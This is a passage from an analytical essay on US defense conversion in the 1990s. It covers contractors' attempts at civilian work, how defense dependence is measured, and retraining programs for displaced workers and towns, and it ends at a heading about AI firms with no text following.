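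A company that kept a surplus plant open in the hope of civilian business also made its remaining weapons more expensive. William Anders, the head of General Dynamics, warned that idle plants became "expensive, unproductive overhead". Jerrold Lundquist argued in the Harvard Business Review that the industry had so many surplus plants that a company could stay profitable only by shrinking faster than the industry as a whole, or about 7 percent a year. Sapolsky and Gholz wanted the government to buy out surplus plants and compensate the workers and towns, because this would be a single expense rather than a continuing one.

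A separate objection was about fairness. In *Do We Need Special Federal Programs to Aid Defense Conversion?*, a 1993 RAND paper, Neu and Kennedy saw no good reason to help only the defense industry. They thought the government should help with any economic dislocation, whatever its cause.

The skeptics were largely right about prime contractors trying to build unfamiliar products for commercial buyers, but their broader claim of "few, if any" successes was too strong. In a 1991 survey of executives at 125 defense companies, about half said their company had tried a commercial venture in the previous five years, and half of those reported a success. The successes included purchases of existing businesses, and the executives were judging their own companies' ventures. Even a rate somewhat below half, though, would be more than a few. Augustine's own company was also selling to several civilian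 agencies at the time.

### The reply that incentives decided the matter

Some of the failures that executives remembered seem to have had causes other than inexperience with civilian products. Boeing had fixed its streetcars before it left the business. By then, federal officials had given up on a national standard design, so each city could demand its own version, and military orders were rising again. Federal transit subsidies then fell by nearly half between 1981 and 1988. Pullman, Budd and General Motors also left the transit business, although all three had experience with civilian products.

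The same thing happened at GE and Ingalls. A GE division that made heat shields for missiles pursued civilian projects and reduced the Pentagon's share of its work from 100 percent in 1967 to 50 percent in 1980. GE lost interest in such projects once the military build-up began in 1981, and it had also started to demand that each of its businesses be first or second in its market. Ingalls went back to building mostly for the Navy. All three might have stayed in civilian work longer if defense had not become so profitable.

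*Defense Conversion: a Tale of Two Methods* (Christian Science Monitor, 1996) argued for incentives based on what defense contractors did in the 1990s. Rockwell, Hughes and TRW had invested in moving their technology into civilian products, and each had cut military sales to less than 40 percent of its total. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and several others had used their cash to buy competitors and remained more than 70 percent dependent on defense. The article concluded that companies of all sizes could convert if they had committed managers and enough money for the two to seven years it took.

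This comparison is weakened by the companies' different starting positions. In 1990, Pentagon contracts were worth about 18 percent of Rockwell's revenue and about two-thirds of Grumman's. Rockwell already had many of the civilian customers and managers that Grumman would have had to find. Incentives probably explain why companies abandoned civilian work that was going tolerably well, but they do less to explain why Rohr could not build a working train door.

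### Demand pull

A government can strengthen the incentive by becoming a customer. This is a form of demand pull, which brings a technology into use through purchases or requirements rather than research funding. The standard example is the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one chip. According to Jay Stowsky in Issues in Science and Technology, the Pentagon and NASA started its spread into civilian products by guaranteeing a market at premium prices.

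This works because manufacturing costs fall with practice. Suppose the first 10,000 chips cost $100 each to make, and the cost falls by 30 percent every time total output doubles. Radio makers will pay only $25. The cost falls to $24 after four doublings, when the manufacturer has made 160,000 chips. Until then no radio maker will buy, so the company cannot get the practice it needs to lower its costs. A government that buys the first 150,000 or so chips for its missiles makes them affordable for other buyers, which a research grant to develop a working chip does not do.

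Powers and Markusen also cited the Air Mail Act of 1925, which created business for early aircraft, and the government's role, mainly through the Pentagon, as a key early customer for computers and communications satellites.

No civilian agency paid premium prices on a large scale to encourage an industry in the 1990s. Stowsky thought the main reason was political, since Congress will pay extra for a technology that protects soldiers but is much harder to persuade to pay extra for cleaner buses. The Clinton administration was also trying to make government purchasing more like ordinary business, and paying premium prices would have contradicted that. Powers and Markusen put more weight on deficit reduction, which left little money for the advanced vehicles and pollution controls that Clinton had promised to invest in. A 1991 highway and transit law provided some new demand, but it was a limited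 exception.

Earlier attempts had also shown how easily civilian demand could disappear. With the streetcar, the federal government had paid 80 percent of cities' capital costs and hoped that a standard design would allow mass production. Under Operation Breakthrough, a program of the late 1960s and early 1970s to mass-produce cheap housing, GE's missile division built factory-made houses until the government ended the subsidies in January 1973. The houses themselves were sound, since GE later made $6 million by selling 450 like them to Saudi Arabia with a Japanese partner.

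The Postal Service was a steadier customer. In 1986 Grumman won a contract to build 99,150 aluminum mail trucks designed to last 24 years, and by 1990 the business had annual sales of $391 million. The civilian agency knew what it wanted, ordered in large numbers and kept buying. But a separate subsidiary built the trucks, so they did little for Grumman's aircraft workers. That subsidiary grew out of the company's search for new uses for its aluminum plants after the Second World War.

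### Investors, mergers and exports

Companies also compared civilian ventures with what they could earn by staying in defense. Wall Street analysts favored "pure play" companies, which stick to a single line of business, and executives had personal reasons to follow that preference. For part of 1991, General Dynamics tied the bonuses of about 25 top executives to its share price, and they received roughly three times their annual base pay. A civilian venture that lost money for its first five years would have been a poor way to raise the share price quickly.

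The Pentagon also encouraged defense companies to consolidate. At a 1993 dinner later known as the "Last Supper", senior defense officials reportedly told executives to reduce capacity and suggested doing so through mergers and sales of divisions. The Pentagon agreed to reimburse some of the costs of combining defense companies, expecting cheaper weapons in return, but gave no such help to contractors that bought commercial companies to learn about civilian markets. Powers and Markusen cite its estimate of $775 million for five defense mergers, nearly as much as the TRP awarded to about 250 projects in its first two competitions.

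Mergers could also end civilian projects under way, because managers had to combine two large companies and pay off the debt. The Christian Science Monitor article reported that Northrop's takeover stopped Grumman's conversion efforts on Long Island, and that Loral's purchase of Librascope sidelined similar work in Los Angeles. It did not say how promising those projects had been.

Contractors could also avoid learning a new business by selling weapons abroad. When the Office of Technology Assessment asked contractors how the government could help, most ranked looser export controls first. Powers and Markusen report that the government spent $7.8 billion promoting arms sales in 1996–97. That figure overstates the help to contractors, since it includes giveaways of surplus military equipment as well as grants and loans to foreign buyers.

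Exports could not replace the orders that the industry as a whole had lost. The American share of the world arms market rose from about a quarter to about a half between 1985 and 1995, but the market shrank by more than half, so American sales probably did not grow. But a company with a popular fighter or missile could use a foreign order to keep an existing production line running, without having to design a new product or find a new kind of customer.

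## Measuring how far contractors moved

Analysts usually judge whether a contractor moved into civilian work by its defense dependence, the share of its sales that comes from defense. They like this measure because companies often publish it, but it can fall substantially even if a company has sold no new civilian products.

### Why a falling defense share proves little

Suppose a firm sells $80 million a year to the military and $20 million to civilians, and then loses half its defense orders. The table below shows three things that could happen next.

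| | Defense sales | Civilian sales from its own plants | Civilian sales of a company it buys | Defense share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | $80 million | $20 million | $0 | 80% |
| It does nothing | $40 million | $20 million | $0 | 67% |
| It buys a civilian company | $40 million | $20 million | $40 million | 40% |
| Its plants replace the lost orders | $40 million | $60 million | $0 | 40% |

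The firm that does nothing has lost 40 percent of its sales, yet it looks 13 percentage points less dependent on defense. The last two firms have the same defense share, but only the last has moved any plant or workers to civilian production.

A contractor's defense share of sales can fall simply because its defense sales shrink. If the share starts at *s*, defense sales fall to a fraction *d* of their old level, and civilian sales stay the same, the new share is *ds* ÷ (*ds* + 1 − *s*). With *s* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.5, the new share is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 67 percent. Only a share below the formula's result points to extra civilian sales or the sale of a defense business.

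The defense share of a company's sales can also stay the same while its total sales fall sharply. By Powers and Markusen's figures, General Dynamics drew 90 percent of its sales from defense in both 1989 and 1997, but its real sales fell by two-thirds over that period.

In Los Angeles, the defense share of revenue at aerospace manufacturers even rose during the cuts, from 59 to 65 percent between 1991 and 1993. The Economic Roundtable, a local research group, surveyed 358 defense-related firms in 1993, following up on a survey from two years earlier. Defense sales were falling, but civil aircraft sales were apparently falling faster. If defense sales fell by 10 percent, for example, civilian sales must have fallen by about 30 percent to produce that rise.

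Then the airline business recovered. According to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aerospace Facts and Figures 1997–1998*, the industry's real sales to the US government fell 3 percent in 1996, while its sales to other customers, including airlines and foreign governments, rose 18 percent. A company that made parts for both fighters and airliners would have looked more converted in 1996 than in 1993, even if its managers had done nothing differently.

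A good study would follow the same plants for several years, including those that closed. It would record each plant's defense and civilian sales in constant dollars, and how many of the original employees worked on each. It would exclude sales gained or lost by buying or selling a business, and it would count weapons sold abroad as defense sales. No study of the 1990s appears to have done all of this, so the evidence has to come from several partial studies.

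### Plants that already did both

The most careful survey was conducted in 1991, before the deepest cuts. Kelley and Watkins (1998) used it in *Are Defense and Non-Defense Manufacturing Practices All That Different?* It covered 973 plants in 21 industries that rely heavily on machining, the cutting and shaping of metal with precision tools. These industries include aircraft, missiles, engines, car parts and industrial machinery. The plants were sampled at random within each size group, and 91 percent of those approached responded.

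About 49 percent of the plants did some defense work in 1990, which implies nearly 40,000 defense plants in these industries nationwide. Almost two-thirds of them did defense work only as suppliers to other contractors. The median defense plant made 15 percent of its sales to defense customers, and 80 percent sold most of their output commercially.

A median gives a tiny machine shop the same weight as a missile factory, so Kelley and Watkins also looked at the value of the work. More than half of the defense output in these industries came from plants with mostly commercial sales. About a third came from plants that sold at least 80 percent of their output to defense.

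Kelley and Watkins visited several plants to check that military and commercial work took place side by side. Electroid, a New Jersey company with about 100 employees, made brakes and clutches for photocopiers, packaging machines and Apache helicopters. A worker there might spend one hour on a military part and the next on an industrial one. Parts for nuclear, aerospace and military customers went in blue bins and everything else in tan ones, so workers knew when to follow the more detailed instructions. At Tecknit, which made shielding against electromagnetic interference, defense was more than half the business, but the only difference they found between military and commercial work was in the paperwork at final inspection.

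These results seem to contradict Murray Weidenbaum, who wrote that military and civilian decision making were "almost worlds apart". The disagreement is partly about which companies count as the defense industry. Weidenbaum was mainly describing large prime contractors, which assembled complete weapons, while most of the surveyed plants made parts. Managers at several big contractors told Kelley and Watkins, or had said publicly, that suppliers accounted for 60 to 70 percent or more of their costs. In the survey, among plants belonging to larger companies, 22 percent of those with prime contracts depended on defense for at least half their sales, compared with 12 percent of those that were only subcontractors.

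Even among the largest defense contractors, most corporations did not get most of their sales from the military. MIT News, summarizing an earlier paper by Kelley and Watkins, reports that 67 of the top 100 prime contractors were publicly traded, and they drew an average of 9 percent of their sales from defense prime contracts in the five years to 1988. Only nine of the 67 got at least half their sales from these contracts. These figures exclude subcontracts, so the true shares were somewhat higher.

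Kelley and Watkins went further and argued that defense plants were well placed to diversify. About 66 percent of them had programmable machine tools, which can switch quickly between products, compared with 50 percent of plants with no defense work. Defense plants also exchanged more technical help with suppliers and competitors. But better-equipped plants may have been more likely to win defense orders in the first place, and plants with flexible tools would still have to find customers for their new products.

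A caveat in the earlier paper weakens the argument more. Kelley and Watkins acknowledged that the mix of military and commercial work might be due as much to producers' weakness in commercial markets as to defense contractors' abilities. A plant losing civilian business to imports in the 1980s may have filled its idle machines with military orders. It would have looked well integrated in 1990 but would have had trouble finding more civilian work when the military orders dried up.

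The survey also left out shipbuilding, tanks, electronics, communications equipment and computers. The industries it covered supplied about half of the durable goods bought for defense, and Kelley and Watkins declined to speculate about the other half. The results probably do not apply to ships and tanks, which depended on the military more than almost any other products.

The survey measures how far most plants needed to move away from defense work. A plant that makes 15 percent of its sales to defense would lose at most 15 percent of its sales if every military order disappeared. Fewer than one plant in ten in these industries depended heavily on defense, and Kelley and Watkins wanted conversion policy to concentrate on those. The survey cannot show how those plants fared afterwards. All the plants in the sample had also taken part in an earlier survey in 1986 and 1987, so a third round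 in the mid-1990s could have shown which ones replaced their lost defense sales.

### Rockwell, Hughes and TRW

The Christian Science Monitor's 1996 comparison of large contractors drew on three years of research and listed Rockwell, Hughes and TRW as successes. But it didn't include how much of their business had previously come from defense, so we can't tell from it how far they moved.

Kotkin's optimistic opinion article from the same year, *The 'Silver' Age of State's Defense-Aerospace Economy*, supplies two of them. Defense had fallen from nearly two-thirds of Hughes's revenue in the late 1980s to about 40 percent, and from 50 to 15 percent of Rockwell's over a decade.

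The Hughes figures suggest real growth in civilian sales. If Hughes's defense sales had halved and nothing else had changed, defense's share of the company's sales would have fallen from 65 to about 48 percent. It fell to 40 percent, even though Hughes had bought General Dynamics' missile operations in the meantime. GAO's *Defense Restructuring Costs* describes that purchase as one of five combinations. Most of the civilian growth probably came from commercial satellites and DirecTV, the company's satellite television service. The satellites were close to conversion in the narrow sense, because Hughes used the same engineers and factories for civilian and military spacecraft. DirecTV used the company's knowledge of satellites, but missile plants could not be used to sell television subscriptions.

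Rockwell's case is harder to interpret. Shrinking defense sales alone would have cut its military share from 50 to 15 percent only if those sales had fallen by more than 80 percent. But the decade starts near the peak of B-1 bomber production, which Rockwell finished in 1988, and by 1990 Pentagon contracts were already only about 18 percent of its revenue. If the figures are comparable, nearly all of the fall came before the conversion programs of the 1990s began. Rockwell also expanded further into civilian markets through acquisitions, such as its 1995 purchase of Reliance Electric, which made industrial motors. It had at least one clear success with a military technology, building up a commercial market for GPS receivers.

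TRW offers a small but good example of plant reuse. It had developed gallium arsenide chips for military satellites and communications, and by 1996 it was also selling them for cellular phones. Kotkin reported that the company was considering running its Redondo Beach chip plant around the clock to meet military and commercial demand. TRW was hiring again by then, though largely for new military electronics.

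All three companies had major operations around Los Angeles, where Rutgers University researchers were less impressed by the large contractors as a group. In *Post Cold War Frontiers*, Oden, Markusen and colleagues (1996) blamed the region's heavy losses partly on the contractors having neither plans for other uses of their plants nor confidence in a commercial future. Wall Street was pressing the companies hard. Because they bought components from all over the country, they also had few ties to one another or to local suppliers that might have helped.

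### Sales inside nine large companies

Powers and Markusen, who also worked on the Rutgers research, published total sales and defense shares for nine large contractors in 1989 and 1997. Multiplying the two gives the dollar value of defense and other sales, which is much more informative than the share. The table below gives these values for six of the companies, in billions of 1992 dollars.

| Company | Defense sales, 1989 → 1997 | Other sales, 1989 → 1997 | Defense share, 1989 → 1997 |
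|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 15.1 → 16.8 | 3.8 → 8.6 | 80% → 66% |
| Northrop Grumman | 8.0 → 7.4 | 1.9 → 0.9 | 81% → 89% |
| General Dynamics | 10.1 → 3.3 | 1.1 → 0.4 | 90% → 90% |
| United Technologies | 5.2 → 2.9 | 16.5 → 19.5 | 24% → 13% |
| Textron | 1.9 → 1.0 | 6.4 → 8.6 | 23% → 10% |
| Unisys | 2.3 → 0.2 | 9.1 → 5.8 | 20% → 3% |

Boeing and Raytheon are missing because it is unclear which of the businesses they merged with are in their 1989 figures. Litton is missing because its printed defense share for 1997, 10 percent, is probably an error. The Christian Science Monitor had put the share above 70 percent the year before.

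Unisys's defense share collapsed because the company sold its defense operations to Loral in 1995, as GAO's *Defense Industry* (1997) notes. Loral's own defense business soon became part of Lockheed Martin. Unisys's nonmilitary sales fell by more than a third, so it is misleading to rank the company among the great successes of conversion on the basis of its defense share.

The most surprising company in the table is Lockheed Martin, which the Christian Science Monitor had named as an example of a firm that specialized in defense. Its "other" sales rose by $4.9 billion, more than doubling. Some of this gain must have come from acquisitions, because the 1989 figure combines Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Loral but apparently not the aerospace business that Martin Marietta bought from General Electric in 1993. "Other" sales also include work for NASA and other civilian agencies, a market Martin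 Marietta already knew well. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a company had to choose between buying defense competitors and building a civilian business.

Across the six companies, defense sales fell by $10.9 billion and nonmilitary sales rose by $5.1 billion. Nonmilitary growth therefore made up for less than half of the lost defense sales, even counting acquired businesses. Lockheed Martin accounted for nearly all of the net gain in nonmilitary sales.

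Corporate totals also hide what happened in the divisions that did the military work. GAO's *Defense Downsizing* (1995) criticized earlier studies for relying on those totals and looked instead at six mainly military divisions of large corporations, including General Motors (which owned Hughes) and United Technologies. From their 1980s peaks to 1993, the divisions' sales fell by 21 to 54 percent and their workforces by 30 to 76 percent. By comparison, the 20 leading defense contractors cut employment by an average of 22 percent between 1987 and 1993.

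The six divisions also cut their spending on research and bids by 31 to 71 percent, and their capital spending by 80 percent on average. GAO did not report their civilian sales separately, but a division preparing to enter new markets would probably not have made such deep cuts to the budgets that pay for new products and equipment. All six expected to keep shrinking. The sample was small and GAO did not check the companies' figures, but the figures fit the view that large corporations became less military mostly by shrinking their military divisions.

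### Where the defense businesses went

The three companies that the Christian Science Monitor praised did not stay in both markets for long. Rockwell sold its defense and aerospace business to Boeing in December 1996. Raytheon bought Hughes's defense business a year later, and the Economic Roundtable reported plans for more than 2,000 layoffs in Los Angeles County. Northrop Grumman bought TRW in 2002 and sold TRW's car-parts business. All three companies' defense operations went to firms the Pentagon already relied on for weapons.

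Rockwell ended up almost entirely civilian, but the people who had made its missiles now made them for Boeing. Raytheon became more military. Powers and Markusen expected its purchase of Hughes to nearly double its defense revenue and increase defense's share of its business.

These transactions could change a business's owner without changing its work. Hughes bought General Dynamics' missile business in 1992, and Raytheon acquired it with the rest of Hughes's defense business in 1997, but it made missiles under all three owners. Civilian businesses were sold too. Textron bought Cessna from General Dynamics in 1992, which added to Textron's nonmilitary sales and reduced General Dynamics', although Cessna went on making the same small planes.

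By 2001, mergers and sales like these had turned about 75 major aerospace companies into five prime contractors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Left of the Defense Industry*. This makes it very hard to follow a large contractor through the decade, because it often ended with a different set of plants than it started with.

### Small suppliers

Small suppliers are easier to follow because fewer of them merged. GAO's 1997 report cites a random sample of small California businesses that supplied large military aircraft programs. Of these, 94 percent were still in business in 1995, three years after the starting date, and 3 percent had merged or been acquired.

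That number suggests there was no wave of bankruptcies, but it is weak evidence of conversion, because a machine shop that has lost half its orders and dismissed half its workers is still in business. The sample also started in 1992, so it missed any supplier that had closed in the first years of the cuts.

*California's Shrinking Defense Contractors* (Vernez, Dardia and colleagues, 1996), a RAND study, looked more closely at 25 small suppliers in southern California. Most had shrunk. Electronics and materials firms generally replaced lost revenue more successfully than machine shops and makers of aircraft parts. This fits a little awkwardly with Kelley and Watkins's survey, which covered machining and left out electronics, but it does not contradict it. A plant can have both military and commercial customers and still be unable to find more, especially when airlines are also cutting their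 orders.

Managers at most of the 25 firms believed they could return to their earlier peak output within a few months. The Pentagon would have welcomed this, but it suggests that the firms had kept machines idle instead of putting them fully to civilian use. Few of the firms had used the federal conversion programs, although quite a few had taken money from California to retrain workers.

Some suppliers survived by waiting for defense spending to rise again. The Los Angeles Times' *Aerospace suppliers brace for defense spending cuts* (2010) describes a machine shop in Buena Park that made aluminum parts for the B-1 and B-2 bombers. Its owner had been through several booms and busts in three decades. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had tripled the shop's sales and doubled its workforce to 28, and he was preparing for another slump.

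Some individual companies also succeeded. Illusion Inc., a small military simulation company, moved into museums and film effects and doubled its revenue in each of three years, but it still had only 20 employees. Kotkin also described R&D Laboratories, a satellite company in Culver City whose president expected to raise the nondefense share of its business from 10 percent to nearly half within two years.

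Forecasts like that deserve some caution. When the Economic Roundtable compared firms' predictions about their own employment with what happened, two-thirds were wrong. The predictions were wrong for 74 percent of the firms that expected to grow, 94 percent of those that expected no change, and none of those that expected to shrink. This study is the closest thing to a survey that followed the same firms through the cuts, but its figures for defense dependence cover the region's aerospace industry as a whole, so they do not show which firms had moved.

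### How much of the change was new civilian work

How far contractors moved into civilian work depended on the type of firm. Prime contractors that specialized in weapons converted very little. Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics had lower nonmilitary sales in 1997 than in 1989, and in those years they did almost nothing but shrink and buy and sell defense businesses. Lockheed Martin is the exception, but the published figures do not separate the civilian work it developed from the work it bought.

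Diversified corporations' civilian sales did grow, but by less than the fall in their defense shares suggests. Shrinking defense sales alone would have cut the defense share from 24 to 15 percent at United Technologies and from 23 to 13 percent at Textron. Civilian growth accounts for the remaining two or three points of each fall, and part of Textron's growth came from Cessna. United Technologies added about $3 billion of civilian sales, but much of its civilian business was in elevators and air conditioners, which it had made for years. Its workforce fell by 11 percent over the same period, so the growth did not create enough jobs to absorb the people leaving its defense plants. Hughes probably went furthest in turning military skills into new civilian products, until its owner sold its military business.

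Component suppliers had the best chance of moving into civilian markets, because many already had civilian customers and could use the same machines for military and civilian work. Some did move, particularly in electronics and materials. But no one has estimated the dollar value of their new civilian sales, and the RAND study suggests that even the firms that survived more often shrank than moved. The suppliers that did replace military orders with civilian ones also did so largely without federal conversion money.

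## Helping displaced workers and communities

Most contractors shrank instead of converting, so defense workers usually moved into civilian work by losing one job and finding another. In the 1990s the government retrained some workers after layoffs, trained others while they still had their jobs, and left others to find work on their own.

### The three choices

The case for leaving people to the labor market again rested on economic growth. In the CBO paper *Reemploying Defense Workers*, Thomas, Glass and Smith (1993) expected the economy to add about 2 million jobs a year if it returned to full capacity. The yearly loss of defense jobs would equal about 12 percent of that. Laid-off defense workers could also use the programs open to everyone. Unemployment insurance normally paid benefits for up to 26 weeks, and Title III of the Job Training Partnership Act paid for job-search help and training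 after mass layoffs. Congress might also find a special program for defense workers hard to end once the layoffs stopped.

Supporters of special retraining replied that the government had caused these layoffs, and that some defense skills, such as expertise in stealth technology or Pentagon contracting rules, had few civilian uses. Three counties received more than two-thirds of California's defense contracts, so the layoffs left many people with similar skills looking for work in the same places at the same time.

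Retraining people after a layoff limits spending to those who have lost their jobs, but it is hard to know what to teach them. The Defense Conversion Commission wanted every program to answer "retraining for what?" In Los Angeles, the occupations that officials expected to add the most jobs included retail sales, office work, security and waiting tables. Powers and Markusen found that local offices often showed people such standard lists and asked them to pick a course. The courses typically lasted nine to 12 months, while regular unemployment benefits ran out after six months.

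Training people before a layoff avoids the loss of income, and the employer can say which skills it needs. Companies tend to provide too little general training because a competitor can hire the trained worker away, which is a case for a subsidy. If the layoff comes anyway, the worker has new skills to offer. But the government has to guess which jobs are at risk, and it may pay for training that the company would have bought itself.

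### Who received the money

Federal spending favored people who had worked directly for the military. Powers and Markusen report that about $3.4 billion went to them from 1993 through 1997, compared with $159 million to retrain and re-employ workers laid off by private defense companies. Yet CBO expected the private sector to lose more jobs between 1992 and 1998, about 815,000 compared with 555,000 for soldiers and civil servants. That is roughly $6,200 per expected government job loss and $200 per expected private one.

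The two amounts cover different kinds of help, however. Much of the larger one was probably spent on paying people to leave. In the administration's 1994 request for personnel programs, early retirement, separation pay and temporary health coverage made up $481 million of the $664 million total. The request also included $73 million for the Junior Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which did not help people who had lost their jobs. Greg Bischak, whose totals Powers and Markusen used, may not have counted exactly the same programs as the request.

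The smaller amount, $159 million, is too low. It consists of $75 million for 1993 and about $20 million a year after that, an estimate based on grants from Title III's National Reserve Account. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *The Economic Dislocation and Worker Adjustment Assistance Act (EDWAA) amended*, this account paid for extra projects after events such as mass layoffs and plant closures. It therefore leaves out the regular Title III money that states received by formula. The $159 million also excludes unemployment benefits and the $150 million for retraining that Congress had provided in 1990.

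Defense workers could have received a substantial amount of regular Title III money. The program cost about $1.1 billion in 1995, judging by its cost per person who found a job. Defense workers filed about 6 percent of the unemployment claims that followed mass layoffs in 1990 and 1991. If they made up the same share of Title III's clients, about $65 million went to them in 1995, three times what Powers and Markusen counted for that year.

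A fairer comparison gives a much smaller gap. If the true amount for private workers was four times $159 million, it came to about $800 per lost job. If 72 percent of the $3.4 billion went to paying people to leave, as in the 1994 request, the rest came to about $1,700 per lost government job. On these assumptions, people who had worked for the military still received about twice as much help with finding new work, but not 30 times as much.

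### What happened to the workers

There was no national sample of displaced defense workers, so Powers and Markusen collected several local ones.

| Laid-off workers | Found new jobs | Fall in pay |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys, Flemington, New Jersey (132 people) | 27% after one year | 46% on average |
| McDonnell Douglas, St. Louis | 45% after one year | 44% on average |
| Defense workers in Maine, Massachusetts and Vermont | 49% after 18 months | most often 20–40% |
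| Union members at Lockheed Martin in Georgia and Boeing in Seattle (715 people) | 65% | 20% on average |

Powers and Markusen estimated from such samples and many interviews that most of the workers displaced between 1987 and 1997 ended up in lower-paying jobs. A "sizable minority" lost half their earnings or more, though they did not say how many.

The samples take some care to interpret. Half of the Unisys workers were in retraining after a year, which partly explains their low re-employment rate. The union sample did better, but 23 percent of its members had gone back to their old employer, and Boeing made airliners as well as military products.

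Defense workers do not seem to have done worse than other people who lost manufacturing jobs. Thomas and colleagues studied 13,110 former defense workers who used Title III services between 1988 and 1992. About 60 percent took a pay cut in their new jobs, compared with 61 percent of all Title III participants. Defense workers also used up their unemployment benefits at about the same rate as other workers in mass layoffs.

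Researchers studied the same question in California by tracking workers through government administrative records. RAND's *Life After Cutbacks* tested whether aerospace workers had suffered more than workers in comparable industries. *Special government assistance to defense-dependent industry workers* found that some had suffered substantially, but that their experiences were "not appreciably different" from those of other durable-goods workers, which undermined the case for special programs.

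The Los Angeles Times' *Chronic Joblessness Seen in State's Aerospace Industry* describes a study that used California unemployment data to follow laid-off aerospace workers. In the core Los Angeles area, 60 percent remained unemployed or left the state. Some of those who left may have found good jobs elsewhere, but the California data would not include those jobs.

These findings seem to conflict mainly because researchers made different comparisons. Suppose a missile worker's pay falls from $20 an hour to $14, and a truck worker's falls from $16 to $11.20. Both have lost 30 percent. A study that compares the missile worker's old and new pay would find a serious loss, while a study that compares the two workers' losses would find that the missile worker lost no larger a share.

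Losses of this size were common among displaced workers outside defense. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, cite their earlier research on long-serving workers who lost jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s. Five years later, these workers still earned about 25 percent less than they could have expected had they kept their jobs.

The samples also differ in whom they include. A survey at one closing plant covers workers in a particularly bad position and may miss those who found work quickly and never answered. State records cover far more people but stop covering anyone who moves away. The records are better evidence on whether defense workers needed their own program, and they suggest that these workers did not. Powers and Markusen instead concluded from the similar outcomes that all displaced manufacturing workers needed better help.

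### Training people before a layoff

Title III normally served only people who had lost their jobs or received notice, when it was usually too late to rescue the company. The Labor Department therefore paid for trials that started earlier. *Responses to Defense Cutbacks* (Visher, McCanne and Kogan, 1997) evaluated 19 projects that shared slightly more than $11 million. Nine of them tried to prevent layoffs, at a total of 88 firms, by paying for consultants to help managers plan a move into commercial markets and for training in subjects such as machining, quality control and teamwork.

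The U.S. Department of Labor published a companion volume with results for each project:

- AM General, which made the Humvee, reorganized its work with help from a $500,000 grant that also covered eight suppliers. Defects and costs fell, commercial sales rose, and the company avoided a planned layoff of 400 people. There was less evidence of change at the suppliers.
- In Massachusetts, 20 firms had to match their training grants dollar for dollar. Some increased their total sales and became less dependent on defense, but others lost both military and total sales.
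- Alliant Techsystems, a munitions maker in Minnesota, had no interest in converting. It trained some assemblers as entry-level machinists, and they kept their jobs at least for a while, but it laid off more than 100 other assembly workers during the project.
- In southern California, a machinists' union worked with three firms. The project dropped one after falling out with its managers, and another gave up its plans when its top management changed.
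- Sargent Controls, in Arizona, reduced defense to half of its business, but mostly by buying a commercial company.

If the grant saved all 400 jobs at AM General, it cost $1,250 per job, much less than the $5,620 Title III spent in 1995 for each participant who found work. But AM General was already selling a vehicle that civilians wanted, and nobody knows how many of the 400 jobs it would have kept without the grant.

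The evaluation could not determine this for any of the firms because it had no comparison group of similar firms without grants. Researchers visited each project two or three times and interviewed the people involved. The projects also chose promising firms. Massachusetts wanted companies that already had a conversion plan, and when the Arizona project expanded to ten more firms, it looked for ones that were committed to change and not "too far gone".

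The Labor Department concluded that training could help companies stabilize sales and workers keep their jobs. In July 1998 it gained authority to spend Title III demonstration money on people still employed. The American Prospect's *Military Surplus* (2002) called the models "proven", which is too strong. The trials showed that willing companies could use the approach, and that managers could easily abandon it.

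### Bases and company towns

By mid-1993, the Pentagon's Office of Economic Adjustment had helped more than 100 communities since 1961 plan new uses for closed military bases. Former bases became colleges, airports, industrial parks and prisons, though this often took many years. The office had plenty of new work, because Congress had approved the closing of 120 major facilities since 1988, and a federal commission recommended 32 more in June 1993.

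The office paid for plans, and communities had to look elsewhere for money to build anything. The Commerce Department's Economic Development Administration offered grants and loans, but five of the seven communities that the Office of Technology Assessment surveyed had waited more than 18 months for their money.

Planning also fell far short of providing new jobs. The Charleston naval complex in South Carolina was due to lay off about 10,000 civilians. A $500,000 Labor Department project there surveyed 3,000 employers, wrote a detailed community plan and tested two training courses on a total of 20 workers. Even when new employers arrive, the number of jobs on a former base does not show whether displaced workers got them. For example, a college on the site of a shipyard may employ as many people as the shipyard did without hiring any of its welders.

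Towns that depended on a private plant could redevelop the site only if the owner gave it up. The Electric Boat submarine yard in Groton, Connecticut, cut its production workforce from more than 8,000 in 1989 to fewer than 2,000. Local officials first tried to build up tourism. The Foxwoods casino, where wages were low, employed more former shipyard workers than any other employer.

A later project, which the yard's unions helped run, built on the workers' existing skills. It helped some qualify for the building trades and sent others on short courses in computer-controlled machining or fiber-optic installation. Connecticut firms needed such people because many of their skilled workers were retiring.

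### Where the engineers went

Engineers and scientists matter most if the aim is to move knowledge out of a field. At 13 large contractors that answered CBO's survey, professionals, mainly engineers and scientists, made up 35 percent of the workforce, compared with 12 percent in manufacturing as a whole. They accounted for 30 percent of the layoffs, while semi-skilled workers made up 14 percent of the workforce and 22 percent of the layoffs. The companies therefore kept professionals at a somewhat higher rate than other employees.

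The engineers who did lose their jobs often struggled to find new ones, despite their education. In the California study that the Los Angeles Times described, 41 percent of engineers were unemployed for at least 27 weeks, about the same as the 42 percent of workers over 55. *Barriers to Rehiring of Displaced Workers* (Thomas and Ong 2002) also found that engineers displaced from California's aerospace industry were unemployed for long periods and earned less in their new jobs.

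The general programs were a poor fit for laid-off defense managers and professionals. These workers made up 35 percent of the people laid off by the 13 contractors, but only 19 percent of the former defense workers in the Title III centers that CBO contacted. Most of the centers' clients got help looking for a job, and only about one in five enrolled in training. Title III courses also tended to teach basic skills, which professionals such as radar designers did not need.

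Congress created a few small programs that could have moved specialists into other fields. One provided $13 million in 1993 for environmental education, including scholarships for people who had lost defense jobs, but the Pentagon could require graduates to work on its own environmental problems for one to two years.

There seems to be no survey of which fields the engineers entered. State wage records can show that a person has a new employer, but not what the person does there. An engineer who moves from missile guidance to car navigation may look the same in the records as one who moves to another missile project. The known cases, such as the Hughes engineers who worked on civilian satellites, come from companies that had successes to report.

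The government was also unsure that it wanted these people to leave. The Defense Conversion Commission asked the Pentagon to identify the research skills it needed to preserve, and Thomas and colleagues thought technology grants might help preserve them. They estimated that the $881 million for dual-use research in 1993 might support about 16,000 jobs, in a year when private defense employment was expected to fall by 250,000. Engineers probably benefited more from this money than from any retraining program, but much of it paid them to keep working on technologies the military wanted.

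## What AI firms would be permitted to do, and what would have to move

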